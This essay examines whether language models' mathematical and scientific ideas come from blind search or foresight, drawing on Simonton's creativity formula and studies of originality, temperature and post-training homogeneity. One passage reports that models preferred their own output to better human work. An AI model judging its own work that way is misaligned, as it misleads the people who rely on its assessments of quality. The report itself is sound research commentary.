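A Go program can simulate thousands of games in the time it takes to make a move. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because a long proof gives few signs of success before it is finished. In 2026, language models began to solve open problems in large numbers.

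One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Checking every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, more than a billion for 30 variables. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An internal version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and Anthropic has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

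OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, the day before Anthropic's paper appeared. Two laboratories had independently reached the same result on a problem open for a quarter of a century. The idea had apparently come within reach of anyone with a strong enough model, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The idea therefore has zero utility for solving practical problems, although its utility as a refutation is close to 1.

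The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, involved more human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20 and that the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library have verified it. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. Claude then went well beyond him, at one point suggesting how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Alpöge was astonished but also wondered what else the length could have been. Like Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, the idea was unlikely but looked right as soon as it appeared. Such a step needs little blind testing, although the whole proof still needed checking.

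These results came during a few months when AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) as counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs.

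The share of counterexamples matters because blind search should be best at finding them. A program can generate objects and test each one, and a single success settles the question. If AI were succeeding mainly by sheer number of trials, we would expect counterexamples to make up much more than a fifth of its results. This is evidence against the idea that the machines are only trying everything, but it is indirect, since mathematicians often construct counterexamples by careful reasoning and a program can also search for the steps of a proof.

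According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all of its results came from a single agent given a single prompt. Unlike FunSearch, this method used no population of rival candidates. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Claude's work on 3-SAT took 14 million, roughly as many words as a hundred novels. That leaves plenty of room for trial and error within one run. The search has largely moved from an outer program into the model's own reasoning, where Simonton would count it as internal testing.

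A memory for other people's methods partly guides that reasoning. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A mathematician who had never met the trick would have been very unlikely to try it, but its p may have been much higher for a model trained on the papers.

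### Records of failed attempts

Researchers need a record of the attempts that came before a success to tell blind search from directed reasoning. A good record exists for a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved early in 2026. The problem starts with a grid of m × m × m points, each with three one-way arrows to other points. The task is to find a rule that works for grids of different sizes and divides all the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point once. For m = 3, the 81 arrows form three round trips of 27 points each. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth celebrating the solution as an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

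Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solves Hamiltonian Cycle Problem* quotes from Claude's log of numbered explorations. Some of the work was close to blind. Claude tried simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. This found solutions for particular grids but no general rule, and Claude concluded in the log, "Need pure math." Exploration 27 came close but ran into conflicts. Later, Claude worked out why one kind of construction could never succeed and noted that this "kills" the whole approach.

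This record shows the many failures and lack of steady improvement that Simonton expects from a blind search. But whereas Watson's failures with his four pairings eliminated candidates one by one, here a single argument drawn from the failures ruled out a whole family of constructions, including ones the program had never tried. It also indicated what a successful construction would need. The log therefore supports both sides in the dispute over guidance, and shows how quickly a search can alternate between blind and guided variation.

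In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that provides a larger record. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. It generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. If each idea had the same independent chance of success, that chance was probably below 1 in 200, because a higher chance would have produced at least one success in about 95 per cent of attempts with 650 ideas.

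Sumner asked Claude to try again. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent.

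The 650 failures clearly illustrate superfluity, and a useful result on a problem nobody had set is the kind of accident one would expect under BVSR. The successful idea was far from random, however, because it combined recent work on the spacing of the zeros with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri on the same function. Sumner contributed almost nothing except encouragement, which Anthropic thinks helped because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress. Claude's training had given it enough knowledge to find the right papers to combine, but not enough to predict that the combination would work, so its v was low.

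Anthropic published detailed transcripts of this work, but such openness is rare. Its account of how Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm gives the date and the number of tokens but describes no failed attempts. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's results came with the prompts and a compressed summary of what the model had tried. They also report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. The unpublished attempts on the other 3,600 or so would be the most informative. If they contain the same kind of reasoning as the successes, with equally sensible ideas that happened not to work, then even a well-guided model depends on luck and testing. If the model was already pursuing visibly better ideas in the runs that succeeded, it had more foresight than the number of failures suggests.

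## Measuring a language model's ideas with Simonton's formula

The formula c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v) suits language models better than people in one respect. A researcher can give a model the same problem a hundred times and count how often an idea comes up, because the model keeps nothing between sessions unless someone supplies it. But Simonton defined p, u and v in terms of what goes on in one person's head, so anyone applying them to a model has to decide what each one refers to.

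### Rare compared with what

An idea's originality is 1 − p, where p is its probability. For a model's idea, p can be estimated from the model's own answers, from people's ideas or from written language generally, and these estimates can give opposite results. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave more than 60 models a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. The top scorer, gpt-5-4, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Presumably few people would think of that word, so its originality is close to 1 compared with human answers, but only 1 − 39/40, or .025, compared with the model's own. None of the four word tests in the study significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended questions were.

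Researchers can compare a text with written language in general by using perplexity, which measures how improbable the wording is according to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short literary texts in Persian, multiplies a score based on perplexity by a measure of how unusual the text is for its topic. Perplexity alone would be a poor guide, because a poem about the moon can express the usual ideas in rare words, and a random string of words is more improbable than a poem.

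In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) address the question "novel to whom?" by measuring how far a model's response is from a reference set of responses to the same prompt. They argue that researchers can rarely verify that an idea is new in history, except when it solves a known open problem. They also think the difference between new to the model and new to humanity is shrinking as models absorb more of what people have written. The second argument is weaker because a model trained on papers about a technique may still hardly ever suggest it. The technique is then rare among the model's answers, even though it isn't new to the model or to science.

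The model's own answers are the closest match to Simonton's p, but a few words in the prompt can change p, as the hint did in Maier's two-cord puzzle. An originality score therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and settings.

### Tokens, reasoning steps and whole proposals

A language model can word the same idea in a huge number of ways, and the idea's p is the total probability of all of them. Multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in a sentence yields only the probability of that wording, which is almost meaningless as an estimate of p. A sentence of 30 tokens, each with a probability of .5, has a probability of less than one in a billion, and most other sentences of that length are just as improbable, including dull ones. In practice, researchers have to estimate p by collecting many answers, grouping the ones that express the same idea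 and counting the answers in each group.

A step of reasoning is closer than a final proposal to what Campbell called a thought trial. A model that reasons before it answers can consider and reject several ideas, so its final proposal has already survived some selection. A proposal might be rare because the idea seldom comes up, or because it comes up often and the model usually rejects it. For much the same reason, Simonton objected to using finished works as evidence. Whole proposals are more practical to study, though, because researchers can often run one and see how well it works, while a single step of reasoning rarely has a measurable utility of its own.

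### Whose foresight counts

Prior knowledge, v, could be the model's own forecast, another model's judgement or an expert's. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own forecast. Its program proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. It prompts the model several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, runs the test, and then prompts it again with the result included. Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. The program adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the first 10 answers, so its estimate of the model's belief before the test is 9/12, or .75. After the test, it pools all the answers and gets 10/22, or about .45. Because the estimate has crossed .5, the program counts the result as a surprise and searches for more hypotheses in that area.

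People with advanced degrees in science and technology then judged the hypotheses and found 67 per cent of these surprises surprising too. When the program instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11 per cent. Changes in a model's forecasts were evidently a much better guide to what people find surprising than its direct answers. However, more of the surprises were hypotheses that the model had expected to be true but that failed, which puts them closer to problem finding than to creative ideas in Simonton's classification.

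Forecasts also go out of date. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a program overestimates its progress if it keeps comparing new results with the model's original beliefs. If one experiment unexpectedly shows that a fertilizer harms plants, the results of ten small variations on that experiment will look equally surprising, although anyone who had seen the first result would expect them. Watson's v changed similarly each time a pairing of the DNA bases failed.

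A second model is a more convenient source of v. The benchmark in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025), which takes its three criteria partly from Simonton, uses a language model to rate how useful, original and surprising the answers to open-ended tasks are. But the judge's rating of surprise reflects its own training. If the proposing model's training covered a technique that the judge's did not, the judge may rate an idea as surprising even though the proposing model could have predicted its success. An expert's judgement has the same limitation, and is closer to patent law's test of non-obviousness than to a measure of what the creator knew.

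Researchers can also check forecasts against results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads descriptions of two research ideas and predicts which one works better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for the same task. Guessing would be right half the time, so higher accuracy is evidence of some prior knowledge. Giving this test to the model that proposed the ideas would come close to measuring v as Simonton defines it.

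### What a higher temperature changes

Temperature, which many people treat as a model's creativity setting, changes the probabilities of tokens without adding information about which tokens are good. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three tokens with probabilities of .80, .15 and .05 at T = 1 have probabilities of about .59, .26 and .15 at T = 2. The rarer tokens become more likely, but the order of the three stays the same.

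Raising the temperature can make a language model much more likely to choose a senseless token, because there are so many of them. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of .999 and 100,000 senseless ones share the remaining .001 equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the senseless tokens together have a probability of about .32. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, found a similar effect in a small Llama model. At the same temperature, the number of tokens needed to make up 95 per cent of the probability rose from about 1 to about 131, and the text became incoherent.

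A higher temperature therefore tends to raise originality and, beyond some point, to lower utility. If originality rises from .6 to .9 while utility falls from .6 to .3, and v stays at .5, creativity falls from .18 to about .14. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports that as the temperature rose from .25 to 1.5, a model's molecules became steadily more varied, but at 1.25 and 1.5 noticeably fewer were valid or met the requirements. A moderate increase widened the search without reducing the success rate. For stories, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) reports only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty, and a moderate one between temperature and incoherence.

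Some of the extra variety at higher temperatures is in the wording rather than the ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the meaning of models' outputs within a run generally varied most at intermediate temperatures. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected 990 ideas for fitness products from GPT-4o at each of two temperatures and classified them by health goal, psychological need and product type. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of different combinations only from 89 to 97, while 990 ideas from people covered 209. One of the newer models they tested, gpt-5.6-sol, has no temperature setting.

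A higher temperature can raise the creativity score of an idea that hasn't changed. Suppose a model suggests a smart skipping rope in half its answers at one temperature and in 30 per cent at a higher one. The rope's originality rises from .5 to .7, and if u and v stay the same, its creativity score rises by 40 per cent. This happens because rarity is measured among the model's own answers, so any idea the model favoured at the lower temperature looks more original when the answers become less predictable. People's answers are a steadier standard because they don't change with the model's temperature. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a higher temperature made models' word associations more varied and generally less typical of human ones.

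### Telling the model less about the task

Xu and colleagues tried to vary the ideas themselves. They suspected that a model given a full description of a problem will use the usual methods, so they withheld some of the description. They tested five models on 12 tasks in biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience, such as planning a route to Saturn past other planets and predicting the activity of a zebrafish's neurons. They collected 112 proposals for each model, task and condition.

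The model made each proposal in two stages. It first read a description of the task, searched the scientific literature and chose one mechanism to borrow from one paper. Then it received the full task and wrote a program that used the mechanism. The researchers withheld information only in the first stage. In one task, the program had to find genes whose activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. The shortest description of this task mentioned a grid of samples and features to rank, but no genes or tissue.

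Xu and colleagues measured the information in each description by how much it helped small language models predict the full description. The version without genes supplied 11.2 bits, making the full description about 2,400 times as probable (2^11.2). Another version, which named the biological problem, supplied 22.2 bits.

They scored every proposal on the three parts of Simonton's formula:

- **Originality:** GPT-5.6-Sol sorted the 112 proposals into groups that expressed similar ideas, and proposals in smaller groups scored higher.
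- **Utility:** The researchers ran each program and divided its improvement over a standard baseline by the largest improvement that any proposal achieved on that task. Programs that did no better than the baseline scored 0.
- **Prior knowledge:** GPT-5.6-Luna read the full task, the paper and the proposal, and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work.

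With many proposals, 1 − p is close to 1 for most ideas, so Xu and colleagues put originality on a logarithmic scale. If g of n proposals share an idea, its originality is 1 − log g / log n.

| Proposals sharing the idea, out of 112 | 1 − p | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | .98 | .85 |
| 11 | .90 | .49 |
| 56 | .50 | .15 |
| 112 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of scale can change which idea counts as more creative. Suppose one idea appears in 11 proposals and has a utility of .9, another appears in only one and has a utility of .5, and v is 0 for both. When originality is measured as 1 − p, the shared idea scores .81 for creativity and the single one .50. On the logarithmic scale, the shared idea scores .44 and the single one .50. Logarithmic originality also depends on the size of the batch. An idea that makes up a tenth of the proposals has an originality of .49 in a batch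 of 112 but .33 in a batch of 1,000.

### What withholding information achieved

Xu and colleagues compared limited information with four alternatives. One used the same prompt with the full description of the task. The other three were existing prompts for finding papers by analogy, papers in other fields, or the papers the model considered most helpful. In the table, creativity and utility are averages for the top 1 per cent of proposals on each measure, while originality and non-obviousness (1 − v) are averages for all proposals.

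| Method | Creativity (top 1%) | Utility (top 1%) | Originality | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | .530 | .571 | .955 | .713 |
| Same prompt, full information | .462 | .524 | .926 | .609 |
| Search by analogy | .429 | .508 | .914 | .492 |
| Search in other fields | .369 | .531 | .871 | .263 |
| Free search | .117 | .530 | .598 | .104 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of withholding information, which raised top creativity by .068. This is about two thirds of the lead over searching by analogy, but only a sixth of the lead over free search. The rest came from the prompt, which named a scientific field and told the model to borrow from it. The effect is also uncertain, because the two creativity scores have standard errors of .043 and .045, which would give their difference a standard error of about .06 if the scores were independent. The actual standard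 error is probably smaller, since both conditions used the same models and tasks.

The originality scores are easier to interpret as numbers of ideas. On the logarithmic scale, a batch's average score depends only on how evenly its proposals are spread over different ideas. A score of .955 is equivalent to 112 proposals spread evenly over about 91 ideas. The same prompt with full information corresponds to about 79 ideas, and free search to about 17. Withholding information therefore affected variety fairly little once the model had a field to borrow from.

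The methods differed much less in utility than in creativity. The best proposals from free search worked about as well as the best from most of the other methods, but they scored low on creativity because they were common and the judging model rated them obvious. A hospital that wanted the best program for its data would have little reason to prefer the more creative methods unless unusual ideas eventually led to better programs.

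Xu and colleagues also tested descriptions with different amounts of information. As the information increased, average originality and non-obviousness fell substantially, and a smaller share of the proposals generally ranked among the most creative or most useful. They explain this with a model in which an idea's probability is proportional to e^(λa), where a is how strongly the idea is associated with the task and λ grows with the information supplied. A higher λ concentrates the proposals on the most strongly associated ideas, so average originality cannot rise. In this model, withholding information works like raising the temperature, except that it changes the probabilities of ideas rather than tokens.

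The model implies that the best proposal also gets worse with more information, but only if the more useful ideas have weaker associations with the task. That condition would not hold for any problem where the usual method is the best one.

### Learning which proposals to test

Testing every proposal can be slow because some programs could run for up to 40 minutes. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a selector, a language model that reads the task and the finished program and scores the program. They trained it on 40,733 proposals with known results to score the top 5 per cent by utility above the rest. They then had the selector discard the lower-scoring half of 5,783 other proposals for the same tasks. It kept 82 per cent of the top 5 per cent by utility and 79 per cent of the top 5 per cent by creativity, whereas discarding at random would have kept half of each.

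Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are in the top 5 per cent by utility. If the selector removes 500 proposals and keeps 41 of those 50, researchers run about 12 programs, rather than 20, for each top proposal they find. This saves a useful amount of time, but most of the selection still depends on running the programs.

Xu and colleagues then added both parts, limited information and the selector, to the search program SimpleTES. With Kimi-K3 generating the proposals, the modified program finished with higher scores than the original on all five tasks, and it needed fewer tests to pass the original's final score. The score rose from .906 to .918 for finding patterned genes, from .629 to .679 for detecting anomalies in data, and from .940 to .967 for predicting how well a language model will perform after training. On the two tasks where they also tried the parts separately, each part helped, and the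 combination did best.

The count of tests apparently excludes those used to train the selector, which averaged about 3,400 per task. A full run of SimpleTES generated 1,600 proposals, so training a selector this way makes sense only if researchers plan to keep searching for better solutions to the same task.

The winning anomaly detector borrowed its mechanism from the physics of superconductors. In one unusual superconducting state, two mismatched populations of electrons still form pairs, in a pattern that oscillates through space. The program scored how abnormal each data point was in two ways, which often gave conflicting results. It combined the two scores with an oscillating term instead of averaging them. The idea was improbable and it worked, but another way of combining the scores might have worked just as well. If so, the physics helped the model find the idea but doesn't explain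 why it succeeded.

### How well the scores fit the theory

Five researchers at PhD level checked the language models' judgements. They agreed with GPT-5.6-Sol on 84 per cent of the pairs of proposals it had grouped as the same idea and 73 per cent of the pairs it had separated as different ideas. Because they saw the same idea in the other 27 per cent of separated pairs, the groups were probably too small and the originality scores somewhat too high.

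They also rated the non-obviousness of 150 successful proposals, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ratings correlated with GPT-5.6-Luna's at .56, so the model's scores account for about 31 per cent of the variation in theirs. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave proposals made with limited information an average of 3.64, compared with 2.97 for those found by analogy. This supports the main result, but only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how much experts would agree.

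The originality measure fits Simonton's theory quite well. It estimates how likely an idea is to come from one particular generator, much as his p does for one person. But as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure whether an idea is new to science. Every proposal borrowed its mechanism from an existing paper, and a well-known method could get the highest originality score if the model proposed it only once.

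The measure of v fits less well. Simonton calls a variation blind when its creator does not know how useful it will be, while Xu and colleagues call the process blind because the model has less information about the task. A model given the full description may still be unable to predict whether its proposal will work, and one given a short description could choose a method that works on almost any task. Their own scores for v averaged .29 with limited information, .39 with full information and .90 for free search. By Simonton's definition, then, withholding information made the proposals only a little blinder, and requiring the model to borrow from a named field probably had a larger effect.

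But these scores may leave out much of the proposing model's ignorance. A model whose prompt doesn't mention genes can hardly foresee whether its idea will work on them, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna read the full task in every condition. The comparisons with the selector provide better evidence, because each model also ranked its own proposals. These rankings kept far fewer of the top proposals than the selector did, even though the models could see the full task and the finished programs. The models apparently had limited foresight about their own ideas, regardless of how much they knew about the task when proposing them.

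## How varied language models' ideas are, and how well models choose among them

A language model that can't foresee which of its ideas will work needs enough different ideas and a reliable way to choose among them. Researchers often study models' ideas with tests that psychologists designed for people, and a typical model does well on these. In early 2025, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta asked 14 models for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork (*Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, 2025). A program scored the answers for originality. The average answer was at about the 71st percentile of human answers, but only 3 of 1,061 answers reached the human top 10 per cent, compared with about 106 expected if the models' scores were distributed like people's.

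If both sets of scores follow bell curves, these figures imply that the models' scores were about a quarter as spread out as people's. On a second test, which involves listing ten very different nouns, the models' scores varied nearly as much as people's, and over a third of the models' attempts fell below the human average. A single attempt can therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

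### How much the answers resemble one another

Each answer in a set can score well even if the set contains few different ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than those written alone, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop them. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained most, and those who had done well hardly gained at all.

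The stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were also more alike. The increase was modest, about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories, but the writers had turned the model's suggestions into their own stories, which may have hidden some of the repetition.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared people with models, including Gemini, GPT and Llama, on several creativity tests. According to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, which describes the 2026 version of their study, a single answer from a model was typically about as creative as the average person's, or more so, but the models' answers resembled one another far more than people's did. In an earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett report that this difference remained after they allowed for similarities between the models and for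 differences in how models and people write. They caution that these results don't prove that models are equally uniform in all creative work.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models repeat themselves. The researchers gave 20 models 1,100 requests that people would answer in many different ways, such as telling a riddle or recommending a car, and collected ten answers to each request from each model. A classifier trained on human judgements counted two answers as different only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so the same story with renamed characters didn't count as different.

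They also calculated a utility score that combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer a user has an 80 per cent chance of asking for another, and it gives no credit for repeats. Ten answers that each have a quality of 8 out of 10 score 8 if they are all different, but only 1.8 if they are all versions of the same answer.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
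|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers, although they did better when only one answer counted. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had a fairly low utility score, presumably because many of its answers were poor. The eight researchers answered 100 of the requests themselves, and even this small group of colleagues gave more varied answers than most of the models.

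These models are now old, but at least one newer model also repeats itself heavily. In 2026 Albalak and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer each of 100 NoveltyBench requests 64 times and counted an average of 2.8 distinct answers per request.

Two answers to the same question share a topic, so similarity scores can exaggerate how much they have in common. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, therefore compared 18 models on 279 requests using 25 different measures. The usual measure converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its overall meaning. On this measure, the average distance was .101 between two answers from the same model, .176 between answers from different models and .895 between answers picked at random. They combined these into a similarity score:

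(.895 − .176) / (.895 − .101) = .91

A score of 1 would mean that two models' answers differ no more than one model's answers differ from each other. For overlap in wording, the score was .34, so the models say similar things in different words. People also noticed differences that the usual measure of similarity in meaning didn't capture. They rated one pair of answers 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, although the pair scored .85 on that measure.

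Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of freely available models from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models became less alike on 14 of 21, including a measure that compares answers sentence by sentence. Asking several models may therefore add more variety than Wenger and Kenett's results suggest, although Qiu and colleagues did not compare the models with people.

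### How post-training narrows the spread

Post-training is a likely cause of the repetition, because graders usually score one answer at a time. A model that always gives the same top-rated answer therefore scores as well as one that gives ten different but equally good answers.

In a standard mathematical description of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Under the ideal result, each idea's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the idea's rating and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four ideas start with a probability of .25 each, their ratings are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and β is .5. The top-rated idea's probability rises to .78, the two middle ones fall to about .10 each, and the last falls to about .01.

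Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Their average score on the test that asks for ten different nouns rose from 77.4 to 81.4. But among the 400 words each model gave over 40 attempts, the average number of different words fell from 296 to 97. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned models had to do the test by completing a piece of text.

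Other researchers have questioned whether this loss of variety matters. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Shypula and others, who showed that a model can become less varied overall without its good answers becoming less varied. For example, an untuned model might give 60 different answers, 6 of them good, while the tuned version gives 20 different answers, 12 of them good. Qiu and colleagues also cite Constantinos Karouzos and colleagues, who found in 2026 that variety collapses at different stages of post-training depending on the data and the training procedure.

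In some of the most recent work, Qiu and colleagues followed two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through three stages of post-training: imitating sample answers, learning which of two answers people prefer, and practising tasks that a program can check. The average distance in meaning between the two series' answers was .252 after the first stage, .172 after the second and .164 after the third. Most of this convergence came during the preference training. Over the same stages, the models became more distinctive in their use of headings and how they opened and closed their answers.

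None of these researchers measured sightedness (p × u × v), but we can infer from Simonton's formula how post-training should affect it. Suppose post-training raises the probability (p) of a useful idea (u = .9) from .2 to .8, while prior knowledge (v) stays at .5. Sightedness rises from .09 to .36, and creativity falls from .36 to .09. The idea is as useful as before, but it counts as less creative because the model is more likely to produce it.

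This inference assumes that graders reward ideas that work. If they reward polished but useless ideas, p rises while u stays near zero, so sightedness barely changes. Higher sightedness also doesn't necessarily mean less blindness, because Simonton now measures blindness by v alone. A model can assign high probabilities to a few ideas with no basis for predicting whether they will work.

### Attempts to widen the variation

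Changing the prompt can make individual ideas more unusual without making the whole set more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to free models from familiar ideas, reports that some prompts produced rarer ideas. But different models still proposed similar solutions, most of which relied on digital technology.

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, tested forced analogies by asking 140 people and seven models to invent new features for ten ordinary products. For half of the ideas, they had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus for a backpack, and for the other half they had to meet a user's need. About 900 other people then rated the 2,800 ideas from 1 to 5.

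People's ideas had an average originality of 2.93 with a random source and 2.57 without one. Malthouse and colleagues found that exposure to randomness did not make people more creative, but the results may differ because Liu's participants had to use the random source. The models' ideas were more original than people's with or without a source, and on average the source didn't help the models. However, the originality of the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, rose by .12 points with the more distant half of the pairings and by .24 with the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can already reach fairly remote ideas, so only a very remote source helps them.

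The more original ideas generally seemed much less feasible (a correlation of −.74). Among the most original tenth of the ideas from random sources, people's ideas were as original as the models' but scored .81 points lower for usefulness. Given a pickle as a source, one person proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, while a model proposed a car with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. The models were better at turning a random source into something that sounded useful, but the raters saw only short descriptions of products that nobody had built.

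Albalak and colleagues tried to train a system to be more varied. They point out that rewarding a model for a successful idea makes it more likely to repeat that idea, and so less original next time. They therefore left the model that answers unchanged and trained a second, small model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each request. The training rewarded primers that led to good answers, far from the first model's usual ones and different from one another. It multiplied the scores for these three qualities, as Simonton's formula multiplies its terms.

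They compared this with two methods that train the answering model directly, Diversified GRPO and DARLING. The table shows averages for 64 answers per request from a small model, Qwen3-8B. A language model judged the answers' quality.

| Method | Distinct answers | Quality out of 100 | Distinct answers that were also good and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No primer or extra training | 18.1 | 90.5 | – |
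| Untrained primer | 20.0 | 91.7 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 33.4 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 28.1 | 88.4 | 16.4 |
| Trained primer | 45.3 | 85.7 | 22.8 |

An untrained primer barely increased the number of distinct answers, so most of the gain came from training. The trained primers also worked with other models. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2.8 distinct answers to 28.5, and the quality of its answers rose slightly.

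Some of the new ideas probably came from the primers. For a request to describe the first thing a time traveller notices, the primer suggested an object that mixes old and new technology, such as a hand-carved wooden tablet that glows blue. The answer described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with glowing strands of metal. The system as a whole produced more varied answers, but that doesn't mean the answering model had become better at generating them on its own.

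More variety does not always improve the result. In Ono Filho's bin-packing experiment, interruptions produced many more working methods without improving the best one. This is partly statistical. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 400 ideas is on average less than half a standard deviation better than the best of 100. A new source of variation therefore has to produce better ideas, as well as more of them, to improve the best one much.

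### First attempts and unreliable judges

Models may not make much use of variety even when they could. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to human work, and the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported an average of 82 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

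A user can fairly easily correct for a model's reliance on its first attempt by asking for ten versions. Models' preference for their own output is a more serious problem, because a model that misjudges quality may fail to pick the best of the ten.

Developers often use a separate model as the judge. Ono Filho cites a study by Fein and colleagues in which the best ready-made judge agreed with people 73 per cent of the time about which of two pieces of creative writing was better. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Errors add up with more candidates. In a knockout tournament between eight ideas, the best one has to win three comparisons. If it has a 73 per cent chance of winning each, it has a 39 per cent chance of winning the tournament. With 64 ideas, it has to win six comparisons, and its chance falls to 15 per cent.

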